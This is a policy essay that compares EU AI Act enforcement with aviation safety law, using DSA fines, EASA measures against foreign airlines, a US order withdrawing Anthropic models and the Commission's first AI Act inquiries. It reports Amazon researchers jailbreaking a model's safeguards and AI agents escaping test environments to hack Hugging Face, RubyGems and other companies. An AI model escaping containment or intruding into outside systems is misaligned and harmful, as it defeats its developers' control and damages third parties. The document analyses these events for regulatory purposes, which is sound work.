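The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026, although a board of national regulators considered it insufficient, mainly because of the proposed audit. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X then had six months to carry out the plan before submitting an independent audit. Even if X meets this schedule, researchers and the public will have waited more than three years since the proceedings opened. BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026) reports that X is also challenging the fine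 in court, where the United States has asked to intervene on Musk's side.

Temu has moved faster than AliExpress. Its action plan was due by 28 August 2026, and the EU had backed it by 26 October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). AliExpress had until 20 October to submit its plan. It has called its fine disproportionate and reportedly intends to appeal, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026).

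The Commission has obtained promises of change from at least two of the three companies, but it is too early to know how well the companies will keep them. The fines may not be the main reason they made them. Fabbri argues that large platforms may worry more about revealing how they work than about fines of this size, which he calls small-scale. He wrote this before the larger fines on Temu and AliExpress. The threat of daily penalties may also have helped, but the Commission probably can't make that threat under the AI Act.

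### When skipping a test still pays

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker set out a simple way to analyse deterrence in *Crime and Punishment*. Suppose a company breaks a rule whenever it expects to profit from doing so. A fine then deters it only if

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability of having to pay, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from the breach. A regulator can compensate for a low probability with a higher fine, but only up to the legal maximum.

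Imagine a provider with a turnover of €10 billion that is racing a competitor to release a new model. It still has to test whether the model can help with cyberattacks, which would take three months. It expects to earn an extra €100 million in profit if it skips the tests and launches now. The maximum fine is €300 million, so the provider has a financial reason to wait only if it thinks the chance of paying the maximum is greater than one in three.

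That condition is hard to meet because several things have to happen before the provider pays. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the AI Office discovers the missing tests, a 60% chance that the Commission then pursues the case to a fine, and an 80% chance that the fine survives in court. The combined probability is about 29%. Even if the Commission always imposes the maximum, the expected fine is €86 million, which is less than the gain.

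With a lower fine, the provider has even less reason to wait. A fine of €200 million would deter it only if the probability of paying exceeded 50%. A fine of a fifteenth of the maximum, like Temu's, would be €20 million, and the provider would profit from skipping the tests even if it were certain to pay.

Delay weakens the fine further. A company that could earn 15% a year on its money would value a €300 million fine due in two years at about €227 million today, so the probability would have to exceed 44% for the fine to deter. By the time the fine is due, the provider may have replaced the model with a newer one.

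The race can increase the gain from skipping the tests. If the provider expects its competitor to skip them too, waiting could mean losing large customers for good. Avoiding that loss might be worth €250 million, and the probability of the maximum fine would then have to exceed 83% to deter the provider. A provider is therefore easier to deter if it believes that the Commission will also punish its competitors. One well-publicised fine could spread that belief across the whole industry.

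Becker's condition leaves out some reasons to comply. A fine can damage a provider's reputation, encourage lawsuits and worry business customers, and many employees would object to releasing an untested model whatever the expected profit. The condition also describes deliberate breaches better than careless ones, since a provider that forgets a test hasn't weighed the fine against the profit. On the other hand, the people who decide on a launch may care more about beating a competitor this quarter than about a fine that their successors will pay.

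The Commission can't raise the ceiling, but it could make large fines more predictable. Its 2006 guidelines on competition fines allow it to raise a fine above what a company gained from its infringement, where it can estimate that gain. It could publish a similar policy for the AI Act, since Article 101 requires fines to be dissuasive. Under such a policy, the fine in the example would be more than €100 million. Even that would deter the provider only if it were almost certain to pay, so the Commission would have to set fines well above the gain for breaches that are hard to discover.

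## Acting against a company that holds no licence

A fine doesn't stop an activity, so an authority that wants to stop a company it never licensed needs another legal power. EU aviation law requires foreign airlines to obtain a second permission, lets the Commission ban airlines, and will let national authorities prohibit work by companies that have only filed a declaration. In June 2026, the United States used export law to make the AI developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

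### A second permission for foreign airlines

An airline from outside the EU has an air operator certificate from its own country, and no European authority can revoke that certificate. To carry passengers or cargo commercially to or from the EU, the airline also needs a third-country operator (TCO) authorisation from EASA under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 452/2014*. This authorisation can't allow more than the home certificate does, and it is valid only while the home certificate is.

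The airline applies at least 30 days before it wants to start. EASA studies the airline's documents, ramp inspection reports and accident record, and the results of international audits of the home country's authority, rather than repeating the whole certification. If this evidence doesn't give EASA "a sufficient level of confidence" in the airline or its home authority, EASA must investigate further or reject the application, and it doesn't have to prove that the airline is dangerous. Air ambulance and humanitarian flights may start after a simple notification, but the airline must apply for an authorisation within 14 days.

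EASA grades breaches by foreign airlines as level 1 or level 2, much as national authorities do for European ones, but its list of automatic level 1 findings is stricter in places. A foreign airline gets one for refusing access after one written request, rather than the two required for a European airline, or for making a change that needed EASA's approval without obtaining it. Several level 2 findings from one assessment also count as a level 1 finding if they indicate a systemic weakness that lowers safety. The rules for European airlines have no such provision. EASA announced that, from late November 2016, it would issue a level 1 finding to foreign airlines without the essential parts of a safety management system, the process by which an airline identifies hazards and manages risks.

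After a level 1 finding, EASA must limit or suspend the authorisation. It must do the same if it has verifiable evidence that the home country can't properly certify and oversee its airlines, even if the airline has done nothing wrong. EASA lifts the measure once the airline, its home country or both have corrected the problem. If the problem remains 12 months after a suspension, EASA may revoke the authorisation, and it can then wait nine months before processing a new application.

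### Pakistan International Airlines, 2020 to 2024

In May 2020, a Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) aircraft crashed in Karachi, killing 97 people. Pakistan's aviation minister then told parliament that almost 40% of the pilots at the country's airlines had fake licences, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Arab News' *EU safety agency retains ban on Pakistan International Airlines* (2020) reports that the authorities grounded 262 of the country's 860 pilots, including 141 of PIA's 434. EASA suspended PIA's authorisation in June, initially for six months.

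PIA had an open level 1 finding about its own safety management system, and in November 2020 it sent EASA evidence of its corrections. EASA accepted the evidence as a satisfactory first step towards closing the finding but kept the suspension because the European Commission was still investigating how Pakistan issued pilot licences. PIA's return now depended mainly on its regulator, the Pakistan Civil Aviation Authority, which the airline couldn't reform.

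EASA assessed the Pakistani authority on site in late 2023 and lifted the suspension on 29 November 2024, after about four years and five months. A spokesperson told ch-aviation that the authority had made "significant efforts" and that EASA again had sufficient confidence in its oversight. By then, Pakistan had passed a new law on the authority and separated it from the aviation service provider. Because EASA had suspended PIA's authorisation rather than revoking it, the airline didn't need a new one.

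The suspension cost PIA nearly €146 million a year in revenue, according to officials cited by the German broadcaster DW. Over the whole period, that would be roughly €640 million. When Pakistan tried to privatise PIA in 2024, it hoped for 85 billion rupees but received only one bid, of 10 billion, which experts attributed partly to the ban.

After EASA's decision, the United Kingdom also had to suspend PIA. But from 14 August 2020, the UK Civil Aviation Authority let the airline serve Birmingham and Manchester with aircraft chartered from Hi Fly, an EU airline. This exception was sensible because the concern was about PIA's own operation and Hi Fly was under European supervision.

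EASA didn't need to know the cause of the crash to justify the suspension. A TCO authorisation relies on a government's certificates, and when that government announces that it can't vouch for a third of its pilots, those certificates are no longer good evidence that an airline is safe. Fake licences may have had nothing to do with the crash, since the final report blamed human error and poor communication between the pilots and air traffic controllers, according to the magazine Airways. The suspension also gave Pakistan a strong reason to reform its authority, although more than four years is a long time for an airline to wait.

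### The EU Air Safety List

The Commission can also ban an airline outright, under Regulation 2111/2005, by putting it on the EU Air Safety List. Only airlines that want to fly to or from the EU need EASA's permission, but the list stops airlines from flying over the EU as well. It can also include airlines that never fly near the EU, to warn travellers (Delpero, 2026, *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why?*).

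The regulation's criteria cover serious safety deficiencies at the airline, its inability or unwillingness to correct them, and similar failings in the authority that oversees it. The Commission judges these mainly against the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. It may update the list whenever it considers this necessary or a member state asks. According to the European Commission, a committee of national experts normally meets two or three times a year to review possible changes, with special procedures for emergencies. In urgent cases, a member state can also immediately ban an airline from its own territory.

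The 48th update, on 9 June 2026, left 154 airlines on the list. Euronews (2026) reports that 126 of them come from 16 countries whose authorities don't oversee airlines adequately. Another 22 are Russian, and the remaining six are individual airlines from other countries, according to Oslobođenje's *Evropska unija ažurirala listu sigurnosti, 154 aviokompanije imaju zabranu letenja* (2026). At least four in five airlines are therefore on the list because of poor oversight by their home authority. When the Commission bans every airline from a country, it may not know the details of each one.

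This is efficient but unfair to a well-run airline in a badly supervised country. Such an airline can apply to EASA for a TCO authorisation. EASA can then audit it if the airline agrees, EASA thinks it might pass, and EASA's staff can visit safely. Even then, EASA can't issue the authorisation until the Commission has lifted the ban.

In its June update to the EU Air Safety List, the Commission added Air Express Algeria because of the airline's own shortcomings and removed all Kyrgyz airlines in recognition of 20 years of progress in oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* reports that the national experts had unanimously backed the update after meeting in May.

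The two instruments can also be used together. EASA refused Air Tanzania a TCO authorisation over safety concerns, and the Commission put the airline on the list for the same reason, according to AviTrader's *European Commission updates EU air safety list, banns Air Tanzania within EU* (2024). If an airline already has an authorisation when the Commission bans it, EASA must revoke it.

Bans protect people in the EU almost by definition, since banned airlines can't fly there. It's harder to say whether bans make the airlines themselves safer. Kyrgyzstan's removal from the list is encouraging, but many things besides the ban can change in a country over 20 years. Accident figures wouldn't easily settle the question either, because many listed airlines are small and accidents are rare. The airlines that stay on the list are also the ones whose problems haven't been corrected, so they would look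 worse than the rest even if bans worked.

In a survey published by the European Commission (2026), only 8% of Europeans said they would book a flight with a listed airline. Half knew that the list existed, but only 12% checked it before flying. If travellers hear about a listing and act as they said they would, the airline could lose European customers on routes outside the EU, which would give it a commercial reason to improve.

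### Ground handlers that only file a declaration

Ground handlers load baggage, refuel aircraft and remove ice from the wings. Under new EU rules, they must declare to the national authority that they comply with the safety requirements, but they don't need a certificate. The authority acknowledges the declaration, checks that it is complete and gives it a reference number. Ground handlers resemble AI model providers more closely than any other companies in aviation law do, because they inform the authority and then carry on working.

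*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/23* (2025) sets out what the authority can do when a ground handler breaks the rules. Nobody has used these powers yet, because the regulation applies only from 27 March 2028, and some of its information security provisions from 2031. Authorities have until 27 March 2030 to examine every declared company in full at least once.

The authority will grade breaches as level 1 or level 2. Although there is no certificate to suspend, it can limit or prohibit the activities affected by a level 1 finding until the company has corrected the problem. For example, if a company's refuelling is unsafe, the authority can prohibit the refuelling but let the company go on loading baggage.

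These powers are weaker than those over airlines. After a level 1 finding, the authority must restrict an airline at once. It first gives a ground handler a reasonable period to respond, and must restrict it only if it doesn't submit an acceptable correction. If a ground handler misses the deadline for a level 2 finding, the authority "may" raise the finding to level 1, whereas for an airline it must. The authority also inspects ground handlers less often, with a normal cycle of up to 48 months and a maximum of 72.

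The authority has a separate power for emergencies, which doesn't depend on a finding. When it receives information about a safety problem, it must take adequate measures, and the ground handler must comply with them.

The authority must also coordinate with other authorities, where necessary, so that its measures don't interrupt services at the airport. If the only refuelling company at an airport had to stop, airlines that had done nothing wrong couldn't take off. The Commission would face a similar problem if it restricted a model that many companies had built into their products. In aviation, the legislators required authorities to plan for continuity but still gave them the power to prohibit the work.

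A prohibition should also be easy to enforce, because ground handling takes place at airports, where inspectors can enter and work such as refuelling is hard to hide. The authority must inform the airport's operator of findings that matter for the airport's safety, and the operator has its own reasons to keep an unsafe company away from the aircraft.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted partners in cyber defence. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees.

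The order didn't cover Americans, but the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Disabling them took only hours, and the company's other models stayed available.

Commerce's action was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards (known as jailbreaking) and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as described by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser. Sacks says that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that Commerce acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

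Anthropic says the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing that other models couldn't do. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could demonstrate how to exploit the one for which Fable had produced code. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this capability from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but its claim is specific and others can test it, while the government's published case is much vaguer.

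The government also had no published standard for when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model. Ten days earlier, the White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Just Security, a legal website, reports speculation that Commerce singled out Anthropic because of its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Without a clear standard, such suspicions are hard to disprove even if the safety concern was genuine.

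### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which under US export law lets it notify a single company confidentially that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

The legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by customers from certain countries, including Russia and China, but Commerce restricted foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither provision establishes that a person who uses a model over the internet has received an export.

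US law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Handing over a model's weights would probably count, because whoever has them can run the model. But an ordinary user only sends a question and receives an answer, and the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology isn't a release. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

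Commerce could argue that a user can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign developers of doing this. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could themselves count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop, for example, equipment for cyberattacks. That might justify blocking those answers, but the order covered the models as a whole. Judging by the published arguments, Commerce had a reasonable case for controlling the weights but a poor one for cutting off ordinary users abroad.

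A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but Anthropic complied with the order while disagreeing with it. Doubts about the order's legal basis did not delay its effect, as with the Commission's disputed power to order interim measures. A company usually has to obey an order from its own government before challenging it, and few would risk breaking export law to keep one product on sale over a weekend.

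### The terms of return and the cost

On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations use the Mythos model again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to the Fable model the next day, after about 19 days.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

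According to Cyber Security News (2026), Commerce cited commitments of this kind when it lifted the controls, and reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic didn't keep its promises or circumstances changed. This resembles an aviation authority accepting a corrective action plan, except that the commitments went well beyond the original problem. An airline's plan to correct its training records, for example, wouldn't normally have to include a promise to give the authority early access to future aircraft.

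Lost revenue may have been the smaller part of the harm to Anthropic. The AI Act's maximum fine equals about 11 days of worldwide sales, so a 19-day withdrawal would cost Anthropic more than the fine only if the two models brought in more than about 58% of its turnover. The models had been on sale for three days, and customers could switch to its older models, so the actual loss was probably much lower.

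The order harmed others besides Anthropic. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and several allied governments were already relying on Mythos when they lost access. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected foreign customers to hesitate before committing to American AI, which the same administration was trying to sell abroad. The order also covered foreign researchers at Anthropic, some of whom the company may have needed to fix the problem.

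The episode has also changed how other American developers release models. The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the government's framework for reviewing new models "voluntary" in name only, because everyone has now seen what can happen to a company outside it. The government hasn't published the framework, and the organisation Protect Democracy has sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

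### An added permission or a plain prohibition

| Case | Power | Trigger | Speed | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Foreign airlines** | EASA limits or suspends a second permission | Level 1 finding, or a home authority that can't oversee its airlines | Weeks after the crash for PIA | Correction by the airline, its country or both; over four years for PIA |
| **Air Safety List** | The Commission bans the airline | Serious failure to meet international standards | Two or three reviews a year, faster in emergencies | Proof of improvement; about 20 years for Kyrgyzstan |
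| **Ground handlers** (from 2028) | The national authority limits or prohibits activities | Level 1 finding without an acceptable correction | Immediate once the company fails to offer one | Correction of the breach |
| **Anthropic** | Commerce requires an export licence | A reported jailbreak, with no published standard | Hours | New safeguards and commitments; about 19 days |

A TCO authorisation is an added permission. The airline has to apply for it, and if EASA isn't sure, the airline stays out. The Air Safety List and the ground-handling rules contain prohibitions, so even if the authority has doubts, the company may operate until there is enough evidence to stop it. The drawback of requiring permission is that every company has to apply, including the safe ones, and the authority needs the staff to assess them all.

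The Commerce order formally added a licence requirement for Anthropic, but in practice it was a prohibition. Foreign airlines know before they buy their aircraft that they will need EASA's authorisation, and the same rules apply to all of them. Anthropic learned of its requirement after the launch, from a letter addressed to it alone.

The AI Act only allows the Commission to prohibit models. Under Article 93(1)(c), it can request that a provider withdraw a model. It may also be able to order a withdrawal in an emergency, but its interim powers to do so are disputed.

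### What the Commission can control

In each aviation case, the authority controls an entry point, the rules define what triggers action, and the company has a way to regain access. Commerce controlled the entry point and negotiated a way to regain access, but it had no clear trigger for acting. The Commission's position depends on the provider.

The Commission has less control over entry than a state has at an airport. A state can refuse an airline's aircraft entry to European airspace, but a hosted American model never has to enter Europe. As Tech Policy Press points out, the weights stay on servers in the United States, and only access to the model's capabilities crosses the border. Commerce could rely on Anthropic's offices, staff and servers being on American soil, while the Commission has to rely on what the provider would lose in Europe. A large American provider with thousands of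 business customers, a European subsidiary and years of planned sales would lose a great deal, so it would probably comply with a formal request even if it later challenged the request in court.

The Commission has less leverage over a Chinese provider that earns little in the EU, and may have almost none if the provider also publishes its model's weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls on such models can work only at the right chokepoints. In the EU, the obvious ones are the cloud companies that host the model and the businesses that build products on it. But the Commission addresses its Article 93 requests to the provider. National authorities can act against unsafe AI systems that contain the model, though they would have to do so product by product.

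The AI Act also doesn't let the Commission restrict models just because they come from a country with weak AI supervision. Most of the airlines on the Air Safety List are there because the Commission doesn't trust their home authority, so it doesn't have to inspect each one. Under the AI Act, the Commission would need a separate case against each Chinese provider, even if the problem were the same for all of them.

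The Act also sets no clear trigger for withdrawing a model, leaving the Commission to decide when withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate". The Anthropic case is a good argument for publishing criteria before they are needed. If the Commission withdrew an American model without published criteria, the provider and the US government would probably call it protectionism, and the Commission would have little to cite in reply.

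The way back is the easiest of the three to provide, since the Commission can write the conditions into its request. PIA's experience suggests that the provider should be able to meet them itself, for example by running a missing test or adding a safeguard, without having to wait for its government to change the law, as PIA did.

For American providers, though, the ability to meet even a reasonable condition could depend on the US government. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, giving the AI Office access to a model for an evaluation might break a provider's agreement with the US government, while the Commission could fine the provider for refusing.

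## The first AI Act file, step by step

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had hacked into other organisations' systems. By 6 December, the European Commission had sent both companies questions and was assessing their replies, but it hadn't opened formal proceedings against either. This is an awkward first case because the AI Act exempts much research and testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption still applies when an agent escapes from a test.

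### The break-ins and the duties they concern

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reports for Reuters that both companies told the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly. A Commission official said at the time that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

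An earlier incident came to light later. In May, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't submit the report the AI Act required.

These incidents concern three of the Article 55 duties for models with systemic risk. The first is to assess and reduce those risks. A company may have breached it by not considering that a test agent could escape, or by doing too little to prevent it. The second is to protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. That duty is mainly about preventing theft, but a badly isolated network can also let an agent escape.

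The third is to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice, which both companies have signed, gives them five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI could dispute that the May incident was serious. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as serious harm to health or property, and the contact with RubyGems may not have caused any such harm.

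### The requests of August

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Other reports give later dates, but the Commission's own statements are consistent with his. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that week that the Commission had just used its new powers for the first time. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission announced on 1 September that it had already sent requests to more than 30 companies.

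The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Soares describes one set of questions about security, independent testing and monitoring models after release, and another for providers that hadn't published a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

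A request didn't mean that the Commission suspected the company of anything. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen wouldn't name the recipients and said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, so a provider that ignored one of these letters because of its title would take a considerable risk.

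The Commission then took a sharper tone in public. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers "to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### Further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over the break-ins. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the report by the incident-tracking website Bot Mutiny, says that the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

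It isn't clear exactly when the Commission first asked about the break-ins themselves. In a speech on the same day, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, which are the topics of the August requests. She didn't name any company. She had given more detail on 9 October. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

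By November, the Commission had asked both companies for additional information about the incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, attributes this account to the news service Rapporteur. The Commission therefore probably sent general questions in August and more specific ones in October or November.

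On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. As of 6 December, the Commission had not yet opened proceedings. Opening them would not establish a breach.

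### Whether the research exemption applies

Under Article 2(8), the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks nobody who wrote the law foresaw agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

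The text supports his last point. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to others, and a company that loses control of an agent hasn't supplied it to anyone. Hugging Face was the agent's victim and hadn't received it as a customer of OpenAI.

An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The incident also affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for having a rule about escapes, but a weaker argument that the AI Act already contains one, because Article 2(8) depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, not on whether the model has affected it.

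The second answer doesn't depend on the escape. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training. Bloomberg's sources similarly argued that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

This is the Commission's better argument, because Article 55 covers risks that may stem from the "development" of a model. That word would have little purpose if a provider could ignore every risk until launch. According to Lexis+, a legal information service, the Commission also recognises in its published answers on general-purpose models that some other duties, such as notification, relate to the development stage.

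Scannell's side can reasonably reply that Article 55 applies to providers, which the Act defines as companies that place a model on the market. A company that tests a model but never sells it may therefore never become its provider. On this reading, a company that intends to sell a model has to consider the risks of developing it, but the Commission can't penalise a company for an experiment it abandons.

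Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market. He also asks whether a company can defend itself by saying it didn't want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. Under Article 101, they would have to, because a fine requires intention or negligence.

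An exception to the exemption probably doesn't help the Commission. Article 2(8) doesn't exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents did end up in the real world, but a company that meant to keep its agent in a closed environment wasn't running such a trial.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, offers another way round the exemption. It argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, even if the company hasn't released it. This would matter more if one of the agents had been doing the company's ordinary work than if the company was only testing it.

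The dispute may depend on whether each model was already on sale. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the companies placed the models on the EU market. But the Commission declined to say which versions are available in the EU, according to Cornelißen. If a company was testing a model it already sold there, Article 2(8) wouldn't protect it.

The Commission could also avoid much of the argument by investigating the models that the companies do sell. If OpenAI's risk assessment method failed to anticipate a test model's escape, it may also have missed risks in the released models. The break-in would then be evidence of a breach rather than the breach itself. The Commission would have to show that the weakness extended to the released models, but the exemption wouldn't cover those models.

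### Conduct before August 2026

The companies can also argue that the Commission can't fine them over the break-ins, which they disclosed before its power to fine began on 2 August 2026. Under a general principle of EU law, an authority can't impose a penalty that didn't apply when the conduct took place.

The Commission would therefore do better to rely on breaches that continued after its power to fine took effect on 2 August. If OpenAI still hadn't reported the May incident by then, that failure would qualify, as would a poor risk assessment that the company hadn't updated. But the company could argue that only the period since August should count towards the fine, which would make the breach look much shorter.

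### The same facts under aviation rules

Suppose that both companies held certificates from an aviation authority, and that the terms included the duties in Article 55 and the companies' own safety procedures. The exemption would then be no obstacle, since EU aviation law doesn't exempt test flights. A manufacturer that wants to fly a prototype without an ordinary certificate of airworthiness needs a permit to fly. The permit comes with approved conditions, such as where the aircraft may fly and who may be on board.

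The authority would probably issue a level 1 finding for each company's escape, because outsiders suffered actual intrusions. It would need to identify a rule the company had broken, most likely the company's own procedure for isolating tests. If the company had followed a sound procedure and the agent had used a flaw nobody knew about, the authority might have no non-compliance to record. It would then have to rely on its separate power to react to safety problems.

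A level 1 finding requires the authority to restrict the activity. It could prohibit hacking tests on any computer with a route to the internet until the company showed that its isolation worked. It wouldn't need to restrict the models on sale, so customers might not notice anything.

A weak risk assessment would be a level 2 finding if the authority treated it separately from the escape. The company would normally have up to three months to correct it. It would also have to identify the root cause, which would mean explaining why nobody at the company had looked for the way out before the agent found it, not just reporting that the agent escaped.

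OpenAI's missing report would probably be level 2 as well, though the authority could choose level 1 if it had evidence that the company had deliberately hidden a serious incident. European aviation organisations normally have 72 hours to file a mandatory occurrence report. To correct the finding, OpenAI would have to send the late report and change whatever had stopped it from reporting on time.

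The table assumes that the authority accepts the companies' own accounts of the escapes by 31 July and issues the other findings on 24 August, when the Commission sent its first requests, and on 21 September, when Soares described the missing report.

| 2026 | The Commission | An aviation authority |
|---|---|---|
| **By 31 July** | Hears from both companies and leaves open whether to follow up formally | Issues level 1 findings for the escapes and prohibits hacking tests with a route to the internet |
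| **24 August** | Sends its first requests to more than 30 companies | Issues level 2 findings for the risk assessments, due by 24 November |
| **11 September** | Says that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases | Assesses the companies' corrective action plans |
| **By 21 September** | Acknowledges that OpenAI didn't report the May incident | Issues a level 2 finding for the missing report, due by 21 December |
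| **October and November** | Asks both companies for details of the incidents and of what they have changed | Lets each company resume its tests once it has shown that its isolation works |
| **24 November** | Has no deadline to apply | Closes the findings on risk assessment, extends the period or raises them to level 1 |
| **6 December** | Is assessing the replies and hasn't opened proceedings | Has restrictions in force for any finding that it has raised |

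The right-hand column follows the rules as written, and real authorities are sometimes slower, as Switzerland's was with JU-Air.

The Commission would have trouble copying the restriction on tests, even if it acted as quickly. The strongest measures in Article 93 concern a model's availability on the market, but the danger here came from inside the companies, and a model that isn't on sale can't be withdrawn. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says a provider can also claim that it has shut down the model and is now using another. He suggests that regulators could restrict internet access until the provider has dealt with the safety problems. The Commission could perhaps request this as a mitigation measure under Article 93(1)(b), but only after evaluating the model.

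### How fast the Commission is moving

The Commission opened no formal proceedings in the 104 days from the first requests to 6 December. That is slow compared with a level 1 finding but normal for the Commission. Under the Digital Services Act, it opened proceedings against X about two months after its first request for information, and against Temu and AliExpress after about four months each. Those cases then took between 19 and 28 months to reach a fine. If the Commission opened proceedings in December 2026 and worked at the same pace, it would decide between July 2028 and April 2029. By then, the companies would probably have replaced the models involved several times.

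The Commission has escalated only by asking for more information, moving from voluntary documents to general requests and then to specific ones about the incidents. Each step was sensible, but no rule required it or set a date for it. Because the replies are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the Commission is taking its time because the answers are incomplete, because its lawyers worry about the exemption, or because the companies have already fixed the problem. No one can know whether the courts would accept its reading of Article 2(8) until it takes a decision that a company can challenge.

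According to the European Commission, the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. Bot Mutiny recounts that the experts warned of inadequate cybersecurity at leading companies and said that many incidents may go unreported. If the panel raised such concerns in a formal alert, the Commission's AI Office could evaluate a model without first showing that the company's answers were insufficient.

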